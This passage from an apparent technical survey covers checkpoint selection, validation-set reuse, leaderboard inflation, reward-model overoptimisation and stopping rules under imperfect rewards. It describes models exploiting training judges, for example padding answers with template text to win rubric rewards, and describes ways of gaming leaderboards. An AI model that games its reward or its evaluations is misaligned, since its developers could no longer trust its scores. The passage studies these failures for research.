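The rule relies on the checkpoints making different mistakes. If most of them give the same wrong answer, they score higher for agreeing, and a checkpoint that has just learned the right answer scores lower because it is in the minority. The rule also requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits arithmetic better than open-ended conversation.

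The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy on the separate test questions, with 95% intervals. The mathematics rows cover 60 runs and validation sets that grew from 32 to just over 300 examples. The commonsense rows cover 12 new runs and validation sets that grew from 32 to 1,024 questions.

| Selection rule | Gain from a larger validation set | Gain over validation loss | Gain over the last checkpoint |
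|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics: agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics: validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Commonsense: accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense: agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
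| Commonsense: validation loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing checkpoints by accuracy or by agreement worked better with more validation data, and both rules beat choosing by validation loss. Neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. A researcher who compared a new rule only with validation loss could report a gain of 0.7 to 1.1 points, even though keeping the last checkpoint gives nearly all of that gain without any validation.

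The commonsense result deserves more weight than the mathematics result because Chang and colleagues settled its method before training began and chose the checkpoints before scoring the test. The mathematics result comes from a new analysis of runs they already had.

The results don't establish whether choosing a checkpoint by accuracy is better than, worse than or equivalent to using the last one. Choosing by accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 mathematical set-ups and hurt in 10, so an average near zero may hide real gains and losses. When 12 of the mathematics runs were given a larger validation set of 1,024 separate questions, the estimated gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34.

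The last checkpoint may be hard to beat here because the runs were short, at most 756 steps, and the learning rate fell steadily towards the end, so the late checkpoints probably differed little. The result also covers only accuracy on the task the model was trained for, so it is not a reason to keep the last checkpoint of a run in which the model has started to exploit its reward, or in which misalignment appears late.

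### When each score shapes the next candidate

The calculation above assumes that the candidates existed before anyone looked at the validation set. But a developer often sees a disappointing score, changes the learning rate or the data, trains again and tests on the same validation set. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. The new candidate depends on chance features of the validation set, so the set no longer gives a fair estimate of its performance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition as one example, so early stopping is itself a form of adaptive reuse.

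They show the danger with data that contain nothing to learn. Each of 20,000 examples has 10,000 variables with random values and a label of plus or minus one chosen by coin flip, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new examples. An analyst puts half the data in a training set and half in a validation set. She keeps the variables that correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves, selects the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and lets them vote on each label. This classifier scores over 63% on the validation set, although its true accuracy is 50%. The score is inflated because she used the validation set to decide which variables to keep, even though she never trained on it in the usual sense.

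Using new questions for every decision would prevent this, and so would using tests written after training. But good questions are expensive. In 2015, computer scientists proposed two algorithms that allow one validation set to be reused more times by limiting what each score reveals about it.

#### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues call their algorithm Thresholdout. The developer has full access to the training set, but can use the validation set only through a program that holds a threshold T, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget B. For each model, the program does the following:

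1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the validation set.
2. If the two scores differ by no more than T, with some random noise added to the threshold, it reports the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the validation score with random noise added, and takes one from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops giving scores.

In step 2, the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. In step 3, the noise hides the effect of any single validation question. The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person. Here it prevents the developer from learning enough about particular questions to fit a model to them.

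The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, every score reported before the budget runs out is within τ of the truth, however the developer came up with the models. Dwork and colleagues prove that this requires a validation set whose size grows in proportion to

ln(m/β)/τ²

multiplied by a factor that grows no faster than B. Here m is the number of models and β is the chance of failure. Because m appears inside a logarithm, the developer can score an enormous number of models as long as few of them overfit.

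The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. To score 100 models to within 5 points, with a 5% chance of failure and a budget of 10, a developer would need about 55 million validation examples under the theorem, while a standard bound for 100 models fixed in advance requires about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues did not intend their theoretical settings for direct use. They chose much looser ones in the experiment with random labels, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% with 10,000 validation examples.

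Fine-tuned language models often do much better on their training examples than on new ones, so many checkpoints would exceed the threshold and soon use up the budget. The proof still works if another estimate replaces the training score. A developer could therefore use an ordinary validation set freely, and access a second set only through Thresholdout to detect when reuse has made the first unreliable.

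#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler algorithm for machine-learning competitions. In a typical Kaggle competition, participants submit predictions repeatedly, and the site ranks them on a public leaderboard using labels they can't see. An ordinary leaderboard reports every score almost exactly, which makes it easy to attack. A participant can submit many sets of random guesses for a yes-or-no task, keep the sets that score above 50%, and then submit their majority vote. Each kept set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

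For a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, a rough calculation gives the final vote a score of about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the luckiest single guess. The difference is the extra inflation from adaptive reuse, beyond the ordinary winner's curse. On examples outside the leaderboard, the vote would be right half the time.

The Ladder prevents the attack by reporting a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. It works with losses, where lower is better, and a margin η:

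1. It starts with a best loss of infinity.
2. For each submission, it computes the loss on the hidden labels.
3. If this is below the best reported loss by more than η, it rounds the new loss to the nearest multiple of η, reports it, and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old best loss.

With a margin of 0.01, losses of 0.300, 0.294, 0.284, 0.288 and 0.268 produce reported values of 0.30, 0.30, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.27. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the reported value can improve only about 1/η times, so even a very long series of submissions reveals little about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt prove that, with n labels and k submissions, a suitable margin keeps the error in the best reported score to the order of

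(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The paper proves that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(ln k / n), even if participants fix all their submissions in advance. The attack produces an error of order √(k/n) on the ordinary leaderboard, which grows much faster than this bound as submissions accumulate.

The drawback is that the participant gets less feedback. She can't tell whether a failed submission was nearly as good as the best or much worse, and a real improvement smaller than the margin goes unnoticed. The right margin is also hard to know in advance, so Blum and Hardt give a version that sets it from the data. It compares the new submission with the best one label by label and requires an improvement of at least one standard error.

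In practice the lost feedback may not matter much. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photograph quality, the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. A few entries in the top ten changed places, but the differences were not statistically significant.

A developer using a patience rule would lose even less, because the rule depends only on whether a checkpoint has set a new best. The Ladder never reports a decline, so it would be a poor choice for someone who wants early warning that a model is getting worse. It also weakens when one person controls several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams in one company could create the same problem if they share a validation set and tell each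 other their results.

### Why reuse often does less harm than the theory allows

These algorithms protect against the worst case, and researchers later checked how often anything like it happens. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had been testing models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. At first, this looks like severe damage from reusing the original test sets.

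The newest models lost less accuracy on the new images than older models did, and the order of the models barely changed. This suggests that the drop had a cause other than years of tuning to the old images, which should have made the newest models lose the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. An ImageNet model that scored 70% on the old set would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model at 80% about 68.6%.

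Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same source, all with correct labels. The versions differed in how readily human workers had matched the images to their categories. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 12 points lower on one version and 2 points higher on another. So a small change in how people collect test images can affect accuracy more than years of reusing the test. Their experiment can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's true accuracy by the same amount, but an equal drop would not affect which model a developer should choose.

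Kaggle provides a wider check, because each competition's final ranking uses a second, private set of labels that no one sees during the competition. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting. In competitions scored by accuracy, any possible effect was typically under one percentage point. Submissions near the top of the public ranking had unexpectedly large gaps between the two scores more often than first attempts did, so the effect was probably real but small.

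The exceptions had unusual test sets. In one competition, the public set had only 90 examples. In another, about 4,000 examples came from seven people, so they carried far less independent information than the same number of examples from different people would.

One reason the results are generally mild is how people use test scores. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who only checks whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Few researchers combine their lucky submissions as the attacker does. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce a fairly narrow range of models. The image classifiers they tested shared many of their mistakes, and when models make the same mistakes, picking the highest scorer benefits less from luck. They say their data do little to favor either explanation.

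Large test sets must also help. The most popular competition in the Kaggle study had 249,344 public test examples and 35,247 submissions. If all of those submissions had been equally good and fixed in advance, the formula for the winner's curse implies that the top score would have exceeded its true value by less than half a point on average. For 10 checkpoints and 300 questions, the same formula gives 5 points. The reassuring studies are therefore weak evidence about small evaluations of language models. Chang and colleagues found an inflation of about 1.3 points with 250 to 2,000 questions per half, without any adaptive reuse.

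### Testing many variants in private

A public leaderboard for language models can suffer from the winner's curse even if every vote is honest. On Chatbot Arena, users give two anonymous models the same prompt and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to the Llama 4 release.

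They also submitted the same checkpoint to the site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. With margins of that size, the best of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also use simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing, but their figures are hard to reconcile. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Their simulated variants also differ in quality, so part of the best one's lead reflects a real preference among Arena users, and only the part that comes from noise is an error. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, and we can't tell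 from those two numbers how much of the gap was luck.

Their main recommendation is that the site publish every score, including those of private variants. Readers would then know how many candidates the top score had beaten and could discount it accordingly, though the score itself would still be inaccurate. Several of the study's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

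Private tests can also work the other way, with the evaluator keeping them secret from the developer. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test tasks, the developer trains a model, and then the evaluator draws the tasks. If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving on others, however much users care about them. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer does best by improving on every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems.

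A single task gives a very noisy score, and drawing k tasks cuts the variance to about 1/k of that. But the developer learns which tasks the evaluator favours from every task it sees. In the model, the bound on the resulting harm after t rounds grows in proportion to

kt/(kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter in use. With 400 such tasks and ten rounds, this fraction is 17% if the evaluator draws 8 tasks each time and 44% if it draws 32. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must keep finding the gaps in its collection and filling them. In a simulation based on a set of exam questions, the harm kept growing when the evaluator never updated its tasks. When it did update them, the harm rose at first and then fell.

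The theory depends on what the developer believes about the private tests, which is hard to measure, and outsiders can't easily audit a test they aren't allowed to see. The theory also separates which tasks a test covers from the random error in a checkpoint's score. An evaluator with a well-chosen private set of questions would still face the winner's curse when comparing ten checkpoints on 300 of them.

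### More data for the wrong measure

Larger validation sets reduce noise, and Thresholdout and the Ladder limit the damage from reuse. Randomised private tests discourage developers from specialising in a known set of tasks. None of these remedies helps when the score measures the wrong thing, as Chang and colleagues' results for validation loss show. On the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 changed the accuracy of the selected checkpoint by only 0.05 points, and that checkpoint was still 0.70 points less accurate than the last one. The extra examples gave a more precise estimate of the loss, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss was still not the most accurate. OpenAI had found something similar when training InstructGPT.

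The same limit applies to a judge that the model has learned to exploit. In the story-writing run, even if the Ladder had reported the training judge's ratings accurately, a developer using them would still have chosen step 460.

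## When does more training on an imperfect reward make the result worse?

In the story-writing run, the training judge's rating kept rising for 140 steps after the stories had started to get worse. Simple mathematics shows why the developer could not have used that rating to decide when to stop, and what else they would have needed to know.

### A model with one unknown number

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, study language-model agents that call software tools during a conversation. They train the agent on one response in the conversation and score it as though the other responses would stay the same. But every response comes from the same weights, so training on one also changes the rest, and the reward doesn't measure those changes. They illustrate the risk with a small model. If x is how far training has moved the policy, then

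proxy(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

true(x) = 1 − e^(−x) − cx

The term cx is the harm that the proxy leaves out. A small increase in x raises the proxy at the rate e^(−x), which shrinks as training goes on, while the harm grows at the constant rate c. The true value stops rising when the two rates are equal:

e^(−x) = c, so x = −ln c

With c = 0.15, the peak is at x = 1.90.

| Point in training | x | Proxy | True value |
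|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True peak (about step 10) | 1.90 | 0.850 | 0.565 |
| Step 60 | 3.47 | 0.969 | 0.449 |

The constant c does not appear in the formula for the proxy, so the proxy curve is the same whether c is 0.08, which puts the true peak at step 22, or 0.45, which puts it at step 2. A developer who knew c could stop when the slope of the proxy fell to c. But more data about the proxy won't help estimate c, because c describes something the proxy doesn't measure.

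Chen and colleagues also added noise to the scores and ran a patience rule, which stops after four checks without a new best score, on 400 simulated runs. When the rule used the true value, it stopped at step 9.2 on average, with a true value of 0.560. When it used the proxy, it stopped at step 19.0 on average, with an only slightly lower true value of 0.547. The proxy curve was so flat by then that four checks without a new best were likely.

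This good result depends on c being small. The rule uses only the proxy, so it would stop at about the same step whatever c is. With c = 0.45, the true value peaks at 0.19 but has fallen to −0.17 by step 19, where x is about 2.4, so the developer would end up with a worse policy than the untrained one.

Chen and colleagues assumed the harm term rather than fitting it to data. They do report a similar pattern in a real run, in which they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on tool-use tasks. Its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 54.5% at step 15, while its score on tasks like the training ones rose until step 35. Each benchmark score comes from a single evaluation, and repeated evaluations of this model could differ by 3 to 5 points, so the true peak may not be at step 15.

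### Curves for reward models

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more preference labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used its scores to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The gold score was the true objective by construction, so they could measure the true objective at any point during optimisation.

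They describe the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

KL = average, over answers y written by π, of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

If the optimised model always gives an answer that the original gave one time in eight, the KL divergence on that prompt is ln 8, or about 2.1. The curves are simpler in terms of its square root, d = √KL.

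Gao and colleagues tested two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the weights stay the same. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other method is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. The gain in gold score over the original model follows these curves:

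R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are positive, and their values depend on the method. Roughly, α is the early rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement.

The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, which gives

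d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 2.2, when d = e² (about 7.4) and the KL divergence is about 55. If training continues to d = e³ (about 20), the gain falls to zero. With the same constants, best-of-n would peak at d = 1.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 25 answers.

The reinforcement-learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in β moves the estimated peak a long way. A developer who believed β was 0.35 would stop at d = 4.8, and one who believed it was 0.25 would stop at d = 13.5. If β is really 0.3, the first developer loses 7% of the best possible gain and the second loses 27%. So on a curve of this shape, a developer who is unsure of β should lean towards stopping early.

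The formulas fit well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. With larger proxy reward models, β was smaller and the peak was higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model. Its trusted score was a win rate judged by GPT-4. But a quadratic curve in d fitted those results about equally well, so the results don't establish that the logarithm is the right form.

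Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline, they note, because if the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, the expected gold score would still rise whenever the proxy rose.

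If this is the cause, new labels on the model's current answers should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer replaced the reward model k times at equal distances, the peak would be k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. They didn't test the prediction, and they expect it to hold only up to some value of k.

### Can a KL limit replace a trusted score?

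A developer can estimate the KL divergence without trusted labels, and so could stop training when it reaches a fixed limit. Many developers do something similar by subtracting a penalty for divergence from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

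A limit on divergence that suits one method can be badly wrong for another. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same improvement, and also the same decline. Part of the reason is that some changes, such as a new habit of phrasing, increase divergence without affecting either score.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour either. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, a model switches to a harmful answer that the original model would have given one time in a million. This adds only 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014, to the average KL divergence. The peak in the illustration above was at a divergence of 55, and a limit near that value would not detect such a change.

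The right limit also depends on how good the proxy is, which depends on how much preference data the developer has. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

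gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{d², ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. The first has the same form as the winner's curse bound, with d² in place of the logarithm of the number of candidates. A divergence of d² allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^(d²) answers, but here the selection is for a real quality instead of an error. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and the developer has learned nothing about the others.

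Once the KL divergence d² exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original policy can't raise the bound on the gain. If p is 0.001, this threshold is 6.4 with 300,000 comparisons and 8.7 with 3 million. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising the KL limit by only about 2.3, and the bound rises by 17%.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so this comparison gives little support for the square root, but tests with larger proxies and noise-free labels did favour it.

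This gives a developer a reason to set a tighter limit when preference data are scarce, but not a specific number. Nobody knows p for a real language model, and the theorem bounds the gain without predicting when a decline begins. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a way of reweighting sampled answers, with no reinforcement-learning runs. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the best n by looking at the gold score. Their results show how high the peak is, but a developer would also need the gold score to find it this way.

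### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs no trusted scores during training. The developer has to supply in advance a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree.

The rule comes from a geometric picture of reinforcement learning. Karwowski and colleagues consider environments with a finite number of situations and actions, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. This list of frequencies is a point in a space with many dimensions. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction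 in the space, the one in which total reward increases fastest.

The environment limits which situations follow from which actions, so a policy can produce only some lists of frequencies. Treated as points, these lists form a solid with flat faces. Training usually starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. The true reward also improves as long as its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When training reaches a face, it can increase the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

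A flat map makes this easier to see. Let the true reward point due east and the proxy point north-east, 45° away.

- Training first moves north-east. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 45°, or 0.71, to the true reward.
- It then reaches a wall that runs 10° west of north. Sliding north along the wall still adds cos 55°, or 0.57, to the proxy for each unit, but it also leads slightly west and so lowers the true reward by 0.17.

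The developer doesn't know where the true reward points. Suppose, however, that it is at most θ away from the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy could reduce some reward within that range if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The developer can measure cos φ, because it is the proxy gained per unit of distance, divided by the length of the proxy's reward vector. This gives the rule, where R₁ is the proxy. Stop before the first step for which

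(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × length of R₁

This resembles the rule for the one-number model, where the developer stops when the slope of the proxy falls to c. On the map, the proxy has length 1 and a bound of 45° gives a threshold of 0.71. The slope drops to 0.57 at the wall, so the developer correctly stops there.

If the angle is within the bound, the true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily during training, the developer stops at the policy with the best worst case on the training path. The worst case is taken over every true reward function of a given size that the bound allows.

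A bound that is too small removes the protection. With a bound of 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so the developer would continue along the wall and the true reward would fall. In the worst case, the result is as bad as with no rule.

The guarantee also means that the rule can stop training too early, because it protects against every possible true reward in the range and only one of them is the real one. If the true reward pointed due north, it would also be 45° from the proxy, and sliding along the wall would add 0.98 to it for each unit, but the rule would still stop training at the wall.

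Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small simulated environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a decline is essential, which seems right because about four-fifths of their experiments showed no such decline.

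#### Where the bound could come from

Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate θ. If the developer learned the proxy from data, they may be able to estimate θ from the learning method and the amount of data. If the developer can evaluate the true reward at some expense, for instance by asking experts, they can use those evaluations to estimate θ directly. The second way is more convincing, but then a method for stopping without trusted scores still depends on trusted scores collected beforehand.

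The choice of answers that the experts evaluate also matters. Scoring ordinary answers shows only how well the proxy agrees with the experts on those answers. But the angle also covers behaviour that the original model almost never produces, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors on unfamiliar answers. An estimate of the angle from ordinary answers could therefore be much too small. To be useful, the evaluations would have to include the strange answers that heavy optimisation tends to find.

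A developer could instead choose a very cautious bound, such as 90°, but then the threshold is the full length of the proxy's reward vector and training has to stop at the first wall. Language models also pose a practical difficulty, because every possible beginning of a text is a separate situation and nobody can list the frequencies exactly. Karwowski and colleagues note that estimating them from samples may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

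### Watching a trusted score during training

The other approach is to pay for a better evaluation and use it sparingly. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* while training models to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, such as giving the right age range for a childhood injury. A cheap judge model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against its criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions.

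In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores on these questions rose at first. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the trusted score fell from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late in that run, every answer reached the maximum length, and most of the text was template material such as repeated headings and placeholder lists.

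They tried to prevent this by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion was certain to be rewarded. The table compares ordinary training with runs that dropped about half the criteria.

| Run (8 billion parameters) | Highest trusted score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
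| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method mostly helps a developer who trains for too long. Someone who stopped at the peak would gain 0.3 points on the medical questions and 2.3 on the scientific ones. Each peak is the highest of about 30 scores, so it is biased upward (the winner's curse), but this bias could explain only a small part of the decline on the scientific questions.

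The medical gains may be due to chance, because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter medical model, which was trained twice with the same settings and half the criteria dropped. The run used in the main comparison averaged 26.2% and the other averaged 23.1%, while ordinary training averaged 23.2%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to explain by a 3-point variation between runs.

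The trusted judge is a language model, and a bias that grew as the answers changed could also have lowered its scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but cite the repetitive answers as separate evidence that quality really fell.

The choice of trusted score can also hide a decline. In another run by Chen and colleagues, the overall benchmark score stayed between 59% and 60% from step 25 to step 45. From step 30 to step 45, scores on two categories they had not trained for fell, one from 72% to 68% and the other from 61% to 53%. A patience rule using the overall score would have kept step 30, which was the better choice here, but the developer would not have known which categories further training was damaging.

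#### Two falls in a row

Even a developer with a trusted score needs a rule for acting on it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose one for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared computers. Their software ends a reinforcement-learning job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score, keeps the best checkpoint, and gives the freed processors to other jobs. This differs slightly from a patience rule because any rise resets the count, even one that doesn't set a new best.

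The paper reports that the method stopped 99.3% of the overoptimising jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones, and that 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimising. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimising jobs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Stopping every reinforcement-learning job at a fixed point caught all the overoptimising jobs but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones.

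All of these figures come from a simulator. Zhang and colleagues assumed that 60% of the reinforcement-learning jobs would peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline, and that the rest would improve until the end, with some noise. They also assumed that the evaluation score was trustworthy. The results show that the rule can separate these two kinds of curve, but they are much weaker evidence about real training.

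When a healthy run's score has levelled off and only independent noise moves it, any three scores in a row have a one in six chance of being in falling order, so a long plateau will almost certainly trigger the rule. That may be harmless if the model has finished improving. But some real curves, like Prechelt's, have many temporary dips, and the rule could stop such a run when it would still have improved.

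The simulator is more informative about the effect of checking rarely. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations came after every 5% of a job's planned training, 9.9% when they came after every 15%, and less than 1% when they came after every 30%, because two falls took so long to appear. The delay wastes computation but needn't harm the released model if the developer saved a checkpoint near the peak.

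### When the true labels will not exist

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem without using a reward. To study what happens when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and fine-tuned a stronger model on its labels, mistakes included. They hoped the strong model would learn the intended task and outperform its supervisor.

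A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels often outperformed the supervisor, but it could also learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the strong model's accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell, sometimes within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the peak gave a better model, but Burns and colleagues used the true labels to find it. They point out that this method wouldn't be legitimate in the situation they were imitating, where people can't provide those labels.

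Holding back some of the weak model's labels as a validation set would not solve the problem. A strong model that has learned to copy the weak model's systematic mistakes will match those labels more often, so its validation score can keep rising after its true accuracy has started to fall.

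## Can logged data alone show which policy to deploy?

In the cases so far, the developer could run every checkpoint and look at what it did. But suppose a hospital has trained 20 policies that recommend drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It can't try them all on patients to see which works best, but it has records of the treatments doctors chose for past patients and the outcomes. A company with a warehouse robot faces the same problem if a bad policy could injure someone.

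The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records, here the doctors' own practice. A target policy is one that the hospital wants to evaluate. Each patient's record is an episode, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a target policy's performance from another policy's records, and offline policy selection means choosing between candidate policies using only such records.

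An ordinary validation example contains the right answer, so we can use it to score any model, but a patient's record shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received. If the target policy would have chosen a different drug, the record doesn't show what would have happened. Off-policy evaluation therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the records include the actions the target policy would take in the situations it would reach.

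### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to episodes that the target policy would have been more likely to produce. If episode i has total reward G_i, then

estimate = (1/n) Σ w_i G_i

w_i = product over the steps of π_e(action | history) / π_b(action | history)

where π_e is the target policy and π_b the behaviour policy. The chances of each response to a treatment are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the hospital needs no model of the disease. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many sets of records, as long as the target policy never takes an action that the behaviour policy would never take.

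A single set of records can still give a useless estimate. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random for ten steps, and the target policy has one fixed choice at each step. An episode matches the target policy with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,024, and every other episode gets a weight of zero. With 1,000 episodes, there is a (1023/1024)^1000, or about 38%, chance that none match and every weight is zero.

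Suppose the target policy always succeeds, so its true success rate is 1. The estimate is 0 in 38% of data sets, 1.02 in 37%, and at least 2.05 in the rest. The estimates average to 1 across data sets, but a hospital has only one data set. With a horizon of 20, only about one episode in a million would match the target policy's actions.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This usually makes the estimate much less variable but adds some bias. In the example, it gives the average reward of the matching episodes, or no estimate if no episodes match.

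Both versions need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which the hospital would have to estimate because doctors don't choose treatments at random with known probabilities. Doctors may also choose for reasons that the recorded context doesn't capture, and *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that standard off-policy methods assume they don't. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody wrote down, the drug will seem worse than it is, however many records the hospital has.

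### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the long product of weights by learning a value function, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the target policy from then on. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a neural network that predicts arbitrary values.
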